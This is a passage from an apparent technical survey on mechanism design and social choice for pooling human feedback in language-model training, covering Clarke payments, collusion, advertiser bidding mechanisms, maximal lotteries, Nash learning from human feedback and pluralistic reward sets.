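Only annotator 1 changes the outcome, so only annotator 1 pays. If annotator 3 reports 3.5 for c instead of 2, c wins as before, but the others' total falls from 3 to 1. Annotator 3 pays 2 for a response worth 2 and ends with 0 instead of the 1 an honest report would have given.

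Under Clarke payments, nobody pays more than they say they gain from changing the outcome, so an honest annotator never does worse by taking part than by staying away. Adding a constant to all of one annotator's rewards doesn't change any payment. Clarke payments therefore suit rewards learned from comparisons, which determine only the differences in reward between responses, but different annotators' rewards must still be measured in a common unit.

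### No other payments will do

In 1977, Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont proved that Groves mechanisms are the only strategyproof mechanisms that always maximise total value, if people may assign any values to the outcomes.

To see why, hold everyone else's reports fixed. Two reports by annotator i that lead to the same outcome must require the same payment, or the annotator would always choose the one with the lower payment. So hᵢ can depend on the annotator's report only through the outcome. Suppose hᵢ were 1 point higher when x wins than when y wins, and the annotator's true values put the total for x half a point above the total for y, with every other outcome far behind. By misreporting so that y wins, the annotator would lose half a point of total value but save a whole point of hᵢ. The mechanism is therefore strategyproof only if hᵢ is the same for every outcome.

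*Groves' Scheme on Restricted Domains* (Holmström, 1979) showed that the result still holds when only some valuations are possible, as long as one can move smoothly between any two of them without leaving the permitted set. Linear rewards with bounded weights meet this condition, so assuming a linear reward model doesn't allow any other payment rules.

Developers could also give up maximising the plain total. In 1979 the economist Kevin Roberts proved that if there are at least three outcomes, each of which can win, and people may have any values, every strategyproof rule with payments picks the outcome that maximises

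w₁r₁(x) + … + wₙrₙ(x) + C(x),

where the weights are nonnegative and not all zero, and C(x) is a bonus fixed in advance. Without payments, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem leaves only dictatorships in this setting, which correspond to giving one person all the weight. With payments, any set of weights is possible. The penalty for drifting from the base policy can serve as C(x).

Max-min is not on the list, and no payment makes it strategyproof. Suppose annotator 2 gives a 2 points and b 3, while annotator 1 gives them either 1 and 0 or 10 and 3. Max-min picks a in the first case and b in the second. Let k be the extra charge to annotator 1 when a wins. For honesty to be optimal, k must be at most 1 in the first case and at least 7 in the second, or annotator 1 would report the first case's values instead. Roberts's theorem does not rule out other strategyproof rules when outcomes are policies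 that people value by their expected reward, because values are then no longer unrestricted. Random dictatorship, for example, is strategyproof but does not maximise any such sum.

### The leftover money

If the group shares annotator 1's payment of 2 points equally, annotator 2 can gain by raising their report for c from 1 to 1.9. Response a still wins, but annotator 1 now pays 2.9 points, so annotator 2's share rises from 0.67 to 0.97.

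A rebate preserves the incentive to report truthfully only if it doesn't depend on the recipient's own report. Developers could, for instance, give each annotator a third of what the other two would have paid in total if they had been the only participants. The rebates are then 1/3, 1/3 and 2/3, which leaves 2/3 of a point undistributed.

Green and Laffont proved that no Groves mechanism balances its budget on every profile. An example with two people shows why. They decide whether to make a change that gives each of them either a gain or a loss of 1 point. Let W be the highest total available, counting no change as zero. The two payments add up to h₁ + h₂ − W, so a balanced budget requires h₁ + h₂ = W in every case. Since h₁ depends only on person 2's report and h₂ only on person 1's, the two cases where both gain or both lose contain the same four h values as the two cases where only one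 gains. W would therefore need to have the same sum over each pair of cases, but it adds up to 2 over the first pair and 0 over the second.

Developers who already pay annotators can keep any surplus, so this failure matters less to them than to a town paying for a park. But Clarke noted that a surplus gives participants a reason to make side arrangements.

### Collusion

Suppose annotators 2 and 3 each add 10 points to their reports for c. The totals become 4, 3 and 23, so c wins. It would still win if either of them were removed, so neither pays anything. Each is 1 point better off than if both had reported honestly, annotator 1 is 1 point worse off, and the winning option's true total falls from 4 to 3. Adding a little over 2 points each would have had the same result.

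The scheme works because either annotator's exaggeration is enough for c to win without the other's. If only annotator 2 exaggerates, they pay 2 for a response worth 1 to them. One person with two accounts could submit both exaggerated reports, so developers would have to check identities as well as reports.

The review *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) notes that learning algorithms can arrive at collusive behaviour without communicating, and that classical definitions of resistance to coalitions don't cover this. This is a problem for any scheme in which AI agents bid repeatedly on someone's behalf.

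### Charging for influence over a pooled opinion

Park and colleagues use Clarke payments for annotators who report probabilities instead of rewards. In their example of manipulation, there are two responses, and the pooling rule takes the lowest probability anyone gives each response, then rescales the results to sum to 1. One annotator gives the first response 60% and all the others give it 20%, so its pooled probability is one third. If the first annotator reports 13/15 (about 87%) instead, the pooled probability rises to exactly 60%.

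To prevent this, they assume that an annotator's utility is minus the distance d between their true opinion and the pool P, minus a charge. The pool minimises the total distance from all reported opinions, and the charge is

cᵢ = Σ d(pⱼ, P) − min Σ d(pⱼ, q),

where both sums leave out annotator i and the minimum is over every possible pool q. This is the Clarke payment with distances in place of values, so the same proof applies.

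The geometric pool fits this scheme if the distance is KL(P ‖ pᵢ). With three annotators, two of whom report 20%, the third faces this choice:

| Report | Pool | Distance from true opinion | Charge | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (honest) | 31.2% | 0.169 | 0.070 | −0.239 |
| 98.2% | 60% | 0 | 0.764 | −0.764 |

The exaggerated report gets the annotator exactly the pool they want, but the payment is too high to make it worthwhile. The best report depends on the direction of the divergence. If the annotator's opinion comes first, as in Park and colleagues' definition, the annotator does best to report two-thirds instead of 60%.

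The assumption about what annotators want is a weaker point. Someone who mildly prefers the first response may say 60% without wanting the model to produce the other one 40% of the time. This distance counts entropy as well as expected reward, so the scheme assumes that annotators value variety. If this annotator cared only about expected reward, measured in the same units as the charge, their best report would be about 31%, because moving the pool further would increase the charge by more than it increased their expected reward.

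Park and colleagues concede that most RLHF systems impose no such costs on annotators. They suggest a government agency could impose them through taxes, or a large company through negative payments. Their experiments don't test the payments.

### Several groups paying for one model

Charges are more natural when the participants are customers. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a setting in which several groups, such as hospitals with different specialities, pay a provider to train one model for all of them. Each group reports its size and a reward model. The provider maximises the sum of the groups' expected rewards, weighted by size, minus a penalty for drift.

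Without payments, a group can nearly always gain by lying. A group that sees some value in every response, but not equal value, can understate its reward for the one it likes least so that the trained model produces it less often. Sun and colleagues therefore charge each group a Clarke payment that counts the drift penalty as part of the total.

With a KL penalty of weight β, a group's utility after paying is

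β log Σ π₋ᵢ(y) exp(rᵢ(y) / β), summed over all responses y,

where π₋ᵢ is the policy that the provider would have trained without group i, and rᵢ includes the group's size. Treating the three annotators in the running example as groups of size one, with β = 1 and equal base probabilities, the policy produces a 58% of the time and b and c 21% each.

| | Expected reward | Payment | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
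| Annotator 1 | 1.94 | 0.80 | 1.14 |
| Annotator 2 | 0.64 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| Annotator 3 | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.79 |

Everyone pays something now, because everyone shifts the policy a little. As β shrinks, the payments return to 2, 0 and 0.

Sun and colleagues also extend the uniqueness result. Group sizes are whole numbers, so one can't move smoothly from one size to the next, as Holmström's condition requires. But a group that gives every response the same reward has no effect on training, whatever its size, so reports with different sizes are connected through these equal-reward reports. For training rules whose results change continuously with the reports, including those with a KL penalty, the payment is therefore unique up to a term that the group can't influence.

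If errors change a reward model's scores by at most ε, a group of size w can gain at most 2wε by misreporting its rewards. Computing the payments is a bigger obstacle, because the provider has to find out which model it would have trained without each group. This takes one extra training run per group, which is feasible for three hospitals but not for thousands of annotators.

Sun and colleagues propose two shortcuts. The provider can choose the best alternative from models saved during the main training run. This requires almost no extra computation but weakens the guarantee of truthfulness, because those models depend on the group's own report. The provider can instead train each alternative only briefly, which preserves truthfulness but may make some payments negative.

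The researchers tested the scheme with versions of the language model Llama-2 7B. One task set harmlessness against humour, and the other set a summary's quality against its faithfulness. The simulated groups could exaggerate their size or shift their reward model away from the other group's. Groups gained from both strategies when there were no payments, but honesty was best when there were. The theorem guaranteed the result with payments, because the researchers searched a small set of blended models exhaustively. The experiment is better evidence that simple exaggeration works without payments.

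### When nobody can find the optimum

The proof of truthfulness requires the mechanism to pick the outcome with the highest reported total. Suppose developers use a quicker search in the running example. It checks b, then a, then c, and stops at the first response with at least 3 points. If everyone is honest, the search stops at b, and annotator 1 pays 1 for a response they value at 1. If annotator 1 reports 0 for b, the search continues to a. Annotator 1 then pays 2 for a response they value at 3, and is 1 point better off.

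Soumalias, Curry and Seuken (2024), in *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising*, reject the classical mechanism for this reason. In their setting, advertisers pay to influence a chatbot's reply, and nobody can search all possible texts or retrain a model for every question. Their alternative, MOSAIC, works as follows:

1. A language model writes M candidate replies.
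2. Each advertiser reports a reward for every candidate.
3. The platform draws one candidate, with probability proportional to exp(total reward / τ) · π_ref / π_gen.

Here π_ref is the probability of the reply under the model that serves the user, π_gen is its probability under the model that wrote it, and τ plays the role of β. As M grows, the distribution of the draw approaches the optimal policy over all texts. The payments make honest reporting optimal for any M.

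MOSAIC is closer to the classical mechanism than this contrast suggests. For a given list of candidates, the draw in step 3 is the exact optimum of total reward minus a KL penalty. With the offset that Soumalias and colleagues add, the expected payment is the Clarke payment for that smaller problem. Optimising perfectly over a short random list, instead of imperfectly over everything, avoids the failure in the example. The list must not depend on the advertisers' reported rewards.

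In tests with two made-up advertisers per question, four candidate replies written with the advertisers' descriptions in the prompt brought the final reply closer to the optimum than 20 written without them. The mechanism needed about as much computation as five normal queries. It can guarantee a benefit only to advertisers whose reward is at least zero for every candidate, because others may dislike a reply that they had no part in.

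### Bidding for the next token

*Mechanism Design for Large Language Models* describes a mechanism that charges advertisers for influence without requiring them to report rewards. The platform has access to each advertiser's language model, which gives a distribution over the next token. Each advertiser submits a single bid, and the platform pools the distributions with weights proportional to the bids.

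Suppose advertiser 1 always wants one token, while advertiser 2 always wants another and bids 1. Under the linear pool, if advertiser 1 bids b, its token has probability b / (b + 1). The platform draws a random number between 0 and 1 and picks advertiser 1's token if the number is below that probability. If the number is 0.2, any bid above 0.25 would have won, so advertiser 1 pays 0.25, as the winner of a Vickrey auction pays the lowest bid that would have won. Averaged over all draws, advertiser 1 pays 0.19 for a 50% chance if it bids 1, and 0.64 for a 75% chance if it bids 3.

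In general, if advertiser i wants the distribution p and a bid of b produces the pool q(b), the expected payment is

½ ∫ ( ‖q(b′) − p‖ − ‖q(b) − p‖ ) db′, for b′ from 0 to b,

where ‖·‖ adds up the absolute differences in probability. (The published formula has the two distances in the opposite order, which would make the payment negative.)

This works only if a higher bid never moves any token's probability further from what the bidder wants. The linear pool meets this condition, but the geometric pool doesn't, despite its advantage with shared evidence. In the earlier example, both parties give the first token 50%, but equal bids raise it to 56%, so a bidder can pay more and get a worse result on that token.

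The scheme also assumes that advertisers won't misrepresent their language models, because they would struggle to find a profitable way to do so. Soumalias and colleagues disagree, and add that an advertiser might pay for every word of "for the cheapest flights to Hawaii, book via" and then lose the bidding for the name that follows.

### Whether the premises fit annotators

Advertisers and corporate customers know roughly what influence is worth to them, because it affects their income. Most annotators have no such stake. If an annotator will never use the model, their truthful report values every response at zero. Developers usually want to know which response is better for users, and Clarke payments give annotators no reason to work that out.

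Where people do have a stake, measuring it in money favours the rich. Suppose annotator 3 is willing to pay 3 dollars per point and the other two only 1. In dollars, the totals are 6 for a, 3 for b and 7 for c, so c wins although a still has more points. Giving annotator 3 a third of the weight each of the others gets would correct this, and Roberts's theorem allows such weights. But developers would need to know how much each person values a dollar, and people would have a reason to claim to be poorer than they are. Large charges also undermine the assumption of quasi-linear utility, because losing a dollar hurts more when a person has little money left.

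Developers could pay each annotator a flat fee and deduct the Clarke payment from it, so that no one has to pay out of pocket. The fee doesn't depend on the annotator's report, so it can be part of hᵢ. If rewards run from 0 to 3, a fee of 3 covers any possible charge. In the running example, annotator 1 would keep 1 and the others would each keep 3. Annotator 1 would probably see the deduction as a fine for disagreeing, with some justification.

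Annotators must also know what each response is worth to them. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (Landolt, Maddux and colleagues, 2025) estimates each person's costs from Bradley–Terry comparisons instead of asking for amounts, then computes Clarke payments from the estimates. With d features and K comparisons per person, the most anyone can gain by lying is roughly proportional to d/√K. In the paper's simulation, households adjust their heating to help balance an electricity grid. With 1,000 comparisons each, a household could gain up to 0.22 by overstating its costs if it was paid what it asked, but only up to 0.03 under the Clarke rule.

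The theorem requires more than d(d + 1)/2 comparisons per person, where d is the number of features. For 15 features, that means more than 120 comparisons, far more than most annotators provide. Annotators in Community Alignment made about 65 each. The theorem also assumes that the developers know how noisy each person's choices are. In the earlier example of the hurried annotator 2, true rewards of 0, 4 and 2 are estimated as 0, 2 and 1. Response a, which is worth nothing to annotator 2, therefore wins. By choosing more consistently than comes naturally, annotator 2 could raise the estimates to 0, 4 and 2 and make b win. Annotator 2 would then pay 3 for a response worth 4, so honest choices are no longer optimal.

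Preferences may also depend on how someone asks about them. The proof that VCG makes truthful reporting optimal still holds if the same preferences govern both an agent's report and its view of the outcome, whatever prompt produced them. The difficulty arises when an agent, or a person, reports under one framing and judges the result under another. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) therefore goes too far in arguing that VCG fails for language-model agents because their preferences change with the prompt.

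Even when honesty is optimal, participants have to recognise that it is. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) tested language models in a sealed-bid VCG auction and found that some bid truthfully more often than others.

### Paying for careful work

Payments to annotators usually have a different purpose from Clarke payments. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) treats annotators as employees whose effort the company can't observe, and designs their pay to encourage careful work. The company mixes in questions to which it already knows the answers and bases pay on how annotators answer them. This works for checking attention, but it can't be used to score answers to contested questions, because they have no known correct answer.

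*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points to older methods for such cases, which pay people according to how their answers relate to other people's. The simplest is output agreement, which pays two annotators if they give the same answer. This rewards annotators for paying attention, but also for conforming. If 60% of the others prefer a, someone who prefers b gets paid 40% of the time for answering b and 60% of the time for falsely answering a.

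The Bayesian truth serum, which the psychologist Drazen Prelec published in 2004, reduces this problem by also asking people to predict how others will answer. It rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. Suppose 40% choose b but the typical prediction was 30%. Each person who chose b then scores log(0.4 / 0.3), or 0.29, while those who chose a score log(0.6 / 0.7), or −0.15. A minority can therefore score higher than the majority. The guarantee is weaker than Clarke's, because honesty is optimal only if the others are honest too and people's own views shape their predictions in a consistent way.

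Some recent systems that combine several language models use similar payments. In *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a platform gives the most influential positions to the agents that report the highest confidence, and adapts Clarke's idea to discourage them from overstating it. In *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (2026), agents bet on their own predictions and can learn from past payouts how much to stake on a given question. Wagering suits questions of fact better than matters of taste, because a bet needs an outcome that settles it.

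## Giving up the single score

Ordinary training turns annotators' reports into one score per response, even when the annotators are truthful. These scores can't represent a Condorcet cycle, in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. A middling score can also result from either general indifference or a split between strong approval and strong disapproval. Developers can avoid these problems by training the policy directly on pairwise preferences or by keeping several rewards.

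### A lottery instead of a winner

Let M(y, z) = 2P(y, z) − 1 be the majority margin of y over z, which is the share of annotators who prefer y minus the share who prefer z. Imagine a game in which two players each name a response without seeing the other's choice. If they name y and z, the first player wins M(y, z) points from the second, or loses points if the margin is negative. The game treats both players alike, so by John von Neumann's minimax theorem there is a way of choosing at random that at least breaks even, on average, against every opponent. This is a maximal lottery, a distribution p with

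Σ p(y) M(y, z) ≥ 0 for every response z, summed over y.

Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, trace the idea to papers by Germain Kreweras in 1965 and Peter Fishburn in 1984. If one response beats every other by majority, the lottery always picks it. In a cycle of three, the lottery breaks even exactly against each response, which requires the probability of each to be proportional to the margin between the other two. In the running example:

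| | Margin between the other two | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.054 (b over c) | 0.25 |
| b | 0.006 (c over a) | 0.03 |
| c | 0.154 (a over b) | 0.72 |

Response c gets most of the probability, even though a has the highest total reward and Borda score and c beats a by only 50.3% to 49.7%. This is because only b beats c, and a beats b so clearly that giving a modest probability to a is enough to make b a losing choice.

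### Nash learning from human feedback

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, train language models on this game. They replace the reward model with a preference model, which reads a prompt and two responses and predicts the pooled win probability. They then look for the policy π whose chance of winning against its most dangerous rival is highest:

max over π of min over π′ of P(π over π′).

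Here P(π over π′) is the chance that a random annotator prefers a response drawn from π to one drawn from π′. The solution is a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that neither player can gain by switching to another policy. For one prompt and a finite list of responses, this equilibrium is the maximal lottery. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* proves that this still holds if indifferent annotators choose at random.

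As in RLHF, developers usually add a penalty for drift. Each player then loses τ times the KL divergence of their own policy from the base policy π₀. The penalised game has exactly one equilibrium, which satisfies

π(y) = π₀(y) · exp(P(y over π) / τ), up to rescaling.

This is the RLHF formula with the reward replaced by the response's win rate against the policy itself. Under a strong penalty, π stays close to π₀, and a response's win rate against π₀ is its Borda score. The method therefore moves from something like Borda towards the maximal lottery as τ shrinks. With equal base probabilities, the running example gives:

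| τ | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.47 |
| 0.001 | 0.29 | 0.02 | 0.69 |
| No penalty | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.72 |

At τ = 0.01, a is still ahead. A developer who adopts Nash learning for its voting properties may get few of them unless the penalty is very weak.

Finding the equilibrium is harder than maximising a reward. A policy that learns to beat its current self may cycle, like a rock, paper, scissors player who always counters the last move. The average of all its past versions would converge, but storing that many language models is impractical. Munos and colleagues' algorithm, Nash-MD, instead trains the policy against a geometric pool of the current policy and the base policy. If the step sizes shrink at the right rate, the KL divergence between the equilibrium and the policy after T steps is at most 8 / (τ²(T + 1)). Guaranteeing a divergence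 below 0.1 takes about 8,000 steps at τ = 0.1 and 800,000 at τ = 0.01. The proof assumes exact updates to a table of probabilities, but language models don't have such a table. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) finds that plain self-play may be unstable and proves convergence for a more realistic class of policies.

Munos and colleagues tested several versions on summarising text, with the language model PaLM 2 Large as the judge. Their best Nash-MD model beat a conventional RLHF model 59.8% of the time, while plain self-play beat it only 48.9% of the time. They warn that the comparison isn't fair to either approach, because the reward model and the preference model may differ in quality.

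*Jackpot!* tested the voting properties by training the small language model Gemma 2 2B on 2,048 simulated comparisons and then having it name a favourite colour. In a population that matched the earlier five-annotator example, RLHF gave nearly all the probability to b, the Borda winner, while the Nash method gave it to a, the majority's favourite. When preferences formed a symmetrical cycle, the Nash method produced each colour about a third of the time, and RLHF settled on one arbitrarily. The experiment confirms the theory for a choice among three one-word answers, but it did not test open-ended text.

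### Majority support against intensity

Compared with always producing a, the maximal lottery in the running example gives annotator 1 an average of 2.21 fewer points and gives annotators 2 and 3 only 0.78 and 0.69 more. If the points are right, this is a real loss. But if annotator 1 merely answers more consistently than the others, the majority is the safer guide. The lottery also never has to compare one person's points with another's, and it has the best worst-case welfare guarantee available from pooled comparisons.

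With two responses, the lottery always picks the one the majority prefers, however small the majority or weak its preference. In the earlier population, 60% mildly prefer y and 40% strongly prefer y′, so the lottery never produces y′, while ordinary training sometimes does.

For the same reason, the lottery does less for minorities than its randomness suggests. Liu and colleagues prove that Nash learning without a penalty mixes several responses exactly when no response beats all the others by majority, and they present this as a way to preserve minority preferences. But mixing requires a cycle or a tie, so a large minority isn't enough to cause it. If 51% of annotators share a favourite, the lottery always picks it, whatever the other 49% prefer. In the running example, annotator 2's favourite appears 3% of the time, compared with a third of the time under random dictatorship.

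Munos and colleagues also argue that the equilibrium changes smoothly as the population changes, whereas the response with the highest reward can switch abruptly. This holds in their example, where every majority is close to two-thirds. But in the running example, if support for c over a fell just below 50%, a would beat both rivals and its probability would jump from 0.26 to 1. Even with 10,000 comparisons of a and c, sampling error would cause this jump about one time in four. Annotator 1 could also cause it deliberately, so maximal lotteries aren't strategyproof. Choosing a over c every time, instead of 95% of the time, would reduce c's support to 48.7% and raise annotator 1's expected reward from 0.79 to 3.

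Some people will object to leaving an answer to chance. Brandl and colleagues think lotteries are easier to accept when a group makes the same kind of decision often, such as where to have lunch. A language model meets this condition, but each user may see only one draw from the lottery. In the simulations Brandl and colleagues cite, the lottery mixed fewer than four options on average when up to 30 were available.

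### Axioms and copies

Brandl and Brandt (2026), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited*, set out the main properties of maximal lotteries:

- *Population-consistency*: if two separate groups would both choose the same lottery, the combined group chooses it too.
- *Condorcet-consistency*: a response that beats every other by majority gets probability 1.
- *Cloning-consistency*: if some responses are next to each other in everyone's ranking, their number doesn't affect the probability of any other response.
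- *Composition-consistency*: in addition, the rule divides the clones' joint probability as it would if they were the only options.

Population-consistency follows from the definition because the combined group's margins are the sums of the two groups' margins. A lottery that at least breaks even in each group therefore also does so in the combined group. The Borda count has this property too, but fails the other three. Random dictatorship has both population-consistency and cloning-consistency, but ignores majorities.

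Brandl and Brandt prove that no rule that selects one or more winners without assigning them probabilities can be both population-consistent and cloning-consistent. Among rules that use lotteries, only maximal lotteries are both population-consistent and composition-consistent. The theorem requires some background conditions, including that the supply of options is unlimited and that adding a single voter can break any tie. When the number of voters is odd and no voter ranks two options equally, there is exactly one maximal lottery.

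*Jackpot!* adds that maximal lotteries satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives in a probabilistic sense. Removing a response that the lottery never picks leaves the lottery unchanged. But in the running example, removing b, which has a probability of only 0.03, raises the probability of c from 0.72 to 1. The colour experiment could not have shown this, because it tested independence only where one colour beat all the others.

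Exact copies of c would share its 0.72 probability and leave those of a and b unchanged, whereas under the Borda count five copies were enough to move b from last place to first. But near-copies can change the lottery however close they are to the original, as Halpern and colleagues point out in their survey. Suppose the developers add a paraphrase of a that every annotator values 0.03 points more. It beats c with probability 50.1%, and it also beats a and b, so it gets all the probability. Counting both versions, a's share of the answers rises from a quarter to 100%. Such a small improvement would hardly have mattered if c had beaten a by a wider margin.

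### A small set of rewards

A maximal lottery still gives everyone the same policy. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, train several rewards instead, each with its own weight and its own policy. The weights sum to 1. Let q(y, y′) be the total weight of the rewards that score y above y′. The set is *ε-pairwise calibrated* if

E[(q(y, y′) − P(y, y′))²] ≤ ε,

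where the average is over prompts and over pairs of responses from the base policy. If 70% of annotators prefer one response, rewards with about 70% of the weight should prefer it too.

A small set of rewards can approximate how the population splits on pairs of responses. Suppose developers could draw k annotators at random and weight those annotators' own rewards equally. For a pair that splits the population p to 1 − p, the expected squared error is p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). So some set of 25 rewards has an average squared error of at most 0.01, no matter how many annotators there are.

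Developers can't observe those rewards, and finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally intractable in general, even for one prompt with known win probabilities. Halpern and colleagues therefore train the rewards one at a time, fitting each to the error that remains after the earlier ones. This requires several judgments of each pair, but developers don't need to know who made each judgment.

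They trained up to eight rewards on each of four datasets, starting from the eight-billion-parameter model Llama 3.

| | Pairs | Judgments per pair | Average majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 9,413 | 4.0 | 63% |
| HelpSteer2 | 21,000 | 3.5 | 74% |
| PersonalLLM | 263,256 | 10 | 76% |
| Reddit TL;DR | 3,217 | 7.6 | 84% |

On all four datasets, two to four rewards matched the votes on new prompts better than any single reward could, and the gains tapered off at around six. But the single reward is easy to beat here, because the comparison treats it as predicting a unanimous vote for whichever response it scores higher. An equal mix of a reward and its exact opposite predicts a 50–50 split on every pair. This useless mix has a lower squared error than the best single reward whenever the average majority is below 75%, as it is on MultiPref and HelpSteer2. The results on the other two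 datasets are more informative, although the votes in PersonalLLM come from models, not people. An ordinary Bradley–Terry reward, which also predicts percentages, would have been a fairer baseline.

A set that matches every pairwise split can still misrepresent the population. If half the annotators rank three responses a, b, c and the other half rank them c, b, a, every pair splits evenly. Every pair also splits evenly if all six rankings are equally common, but then b is the favourite of a third of the annotators instead of none. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that pairwise comparisons can't distinguish such populations, and that developers would have to ask annotators for rankings or for the best of several responses.

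Some rewards in the set may also be extreme, in that they disagree with a random annotator more than β times as often as the best single reward does, plus a margin that depends on ε. Halpern and colleagues prove that, for any β of at least 2, these rewards have at most 1/(β − 1) of the total weight. This guarantees very little on data like MultiPref. With an average majority of 63%, even the best reward disagrees with a random annotator 37% of the time. No reward can disagree three times as often, since that would exceed 100%, so only values of β below 3 matter. For those values, the theorem allows more than half the weight to be on extreme rewards.

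Developers can show the user an answer from each of the resulting policies, merge those answers into one, pick the policy that best fits the user's stated preference, or draw a policy at random according to the weights. The random draw is a random dictatorship with rewards in place of people, and it has the same drawback when a small minority prefers a dangerous answer. For highly contested questions, Halpern and colleagues think a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer than any of these options.

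### Rewards for groups and for individual users

If developers know who made each comparison, they can train a reward for each group, as max-min training does, or for each user. Rewards for smaller groups or single users capture more of the real differences between people, but there is less data to train each one. Most annotators make far too few comparisons to fit a reward with thousands of features.

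Park and colleagues reduce what the method has to learn about each person. All users share a function ψ that compresses a response's many features into a few, and user i's reward is

rᵢ(y) = θᵢ · ψ(φ(y)).

The method learns ψ from everyone's comparisons, so each user's own data only has to determine the short vector θᵢ. It needs users diverse enough for their vectors to cover every direction. When there is too little data to determine even θᵢ for each user, Park and colleagues group similar users and learn one reward per group.

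Halpern and colleagues object that grouping people assumes their preferences carry over from one context to another. Someone who likes blunt feedback on an essay may not want it on a medical worry, and annotators who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply. Their method avoids this assumption, but developers can't use it to determine which policy suits a particular user.

### Does everyone need the same target?

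In the running example, no single response scores more than 4 points in total, while giving each annotator their favourite scores 3 + 2 + 2 = 7. When an answer concerns only the person who asked for it, there may be no conflict until a single target creates one. A single target also tends to suppress the minority's preferences, because training magnifies small majorities. Conitzer and colleagues compare this to a group choosing a restaurant, which can split up if the disagreement is strong enough instead of taking some members to a place they dislike.

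But some answers have to be the same for everyone. An assistant that explains who qualifies for a public benefit can't adopt each applicant's preferred reading of the rules. Conitzer and colleagues argue that if the US federal government adopted two systems that affect all citizens, it would in effect split the country in two.

Other answers affect people outside the conversation. A user may want help writing a threatening letter to a neighbour, and a reward learned only from that user ignores the neighbour's preferences. A shared reward can at least include the preferences of people in the neighbour's position. Personalised models may also reinforce what their users already believe, which is one reason Halpern and colleagues prefer a small set of rewards to one per person. Separate AI systems acting for different people could also conflict with one another.

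A more practical objection is that using several rewards takes more work than using one. With eight rewards, developers must run reward training eight times and train, store and test up to eight policies.

These arguments support shared limits more than shared tastes. Developers could give user i the reward s(x, y) + rᵢ(x, y), where s covers accuracy and harm to others and is the same for everyone, while rᵢ covers matters such as length and tone. That seems better than a fully shared or a fully personal reward, but people will disagree about what belongs in s. For instance, some will see whether a political answer should mention a religious objection as a matter of tone, and others as a matter of accuracy. Developers would also still need a rule for combining people's preferences about s.

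### Choices that no rule makes

Conitzer and colleagues list questions that developers have to answer whichever rule they use:

- *What are the options?* They could be a few sampled responses, every possible response, or probability distributions over responses.
- *Who gives feedback?* Developers can seldom ask everyone the system affects. They could draw a representative sample, let people elect representatives, or let them delegate their say to others. Someone also has to speak for small children and animals.
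- *What do people report?* Feedback should be natural to give, informative and usable in training. Open-ended comments may fail only the last test, while sorting responses alphabetically fails only the second.
- *How should developers combine the reports?* They can merge rankings before fitting a reward, or model each person's ratings and merge those.
- *Which properties matter?* Resistance to clones matters more for chatbot responses than for restaurants. Equal weight for everyone is standard in elections, but developers might want to give experienced annotators more. The "voters" could even be ethical principles.
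- *How should developers treat unsettled answers?* People can become indecisive when a choice has moral consequences, such as who gets a kidney. Correcting for this could remove real information, or serve as an excuse to discard inconvenient views.
- *How many systems should there be?* Developers can divide people into groups before collecting feedback or afterwards.

The choice of annotators can matter more than the choice of rule. With all three annotators in the running example, total reward and the Borda count favour a, while the maximal lottery mostly picks c. Leaving out only annotator 1 would make all three methods choose c, and leaving out only annotator 2 would make them all choose a.
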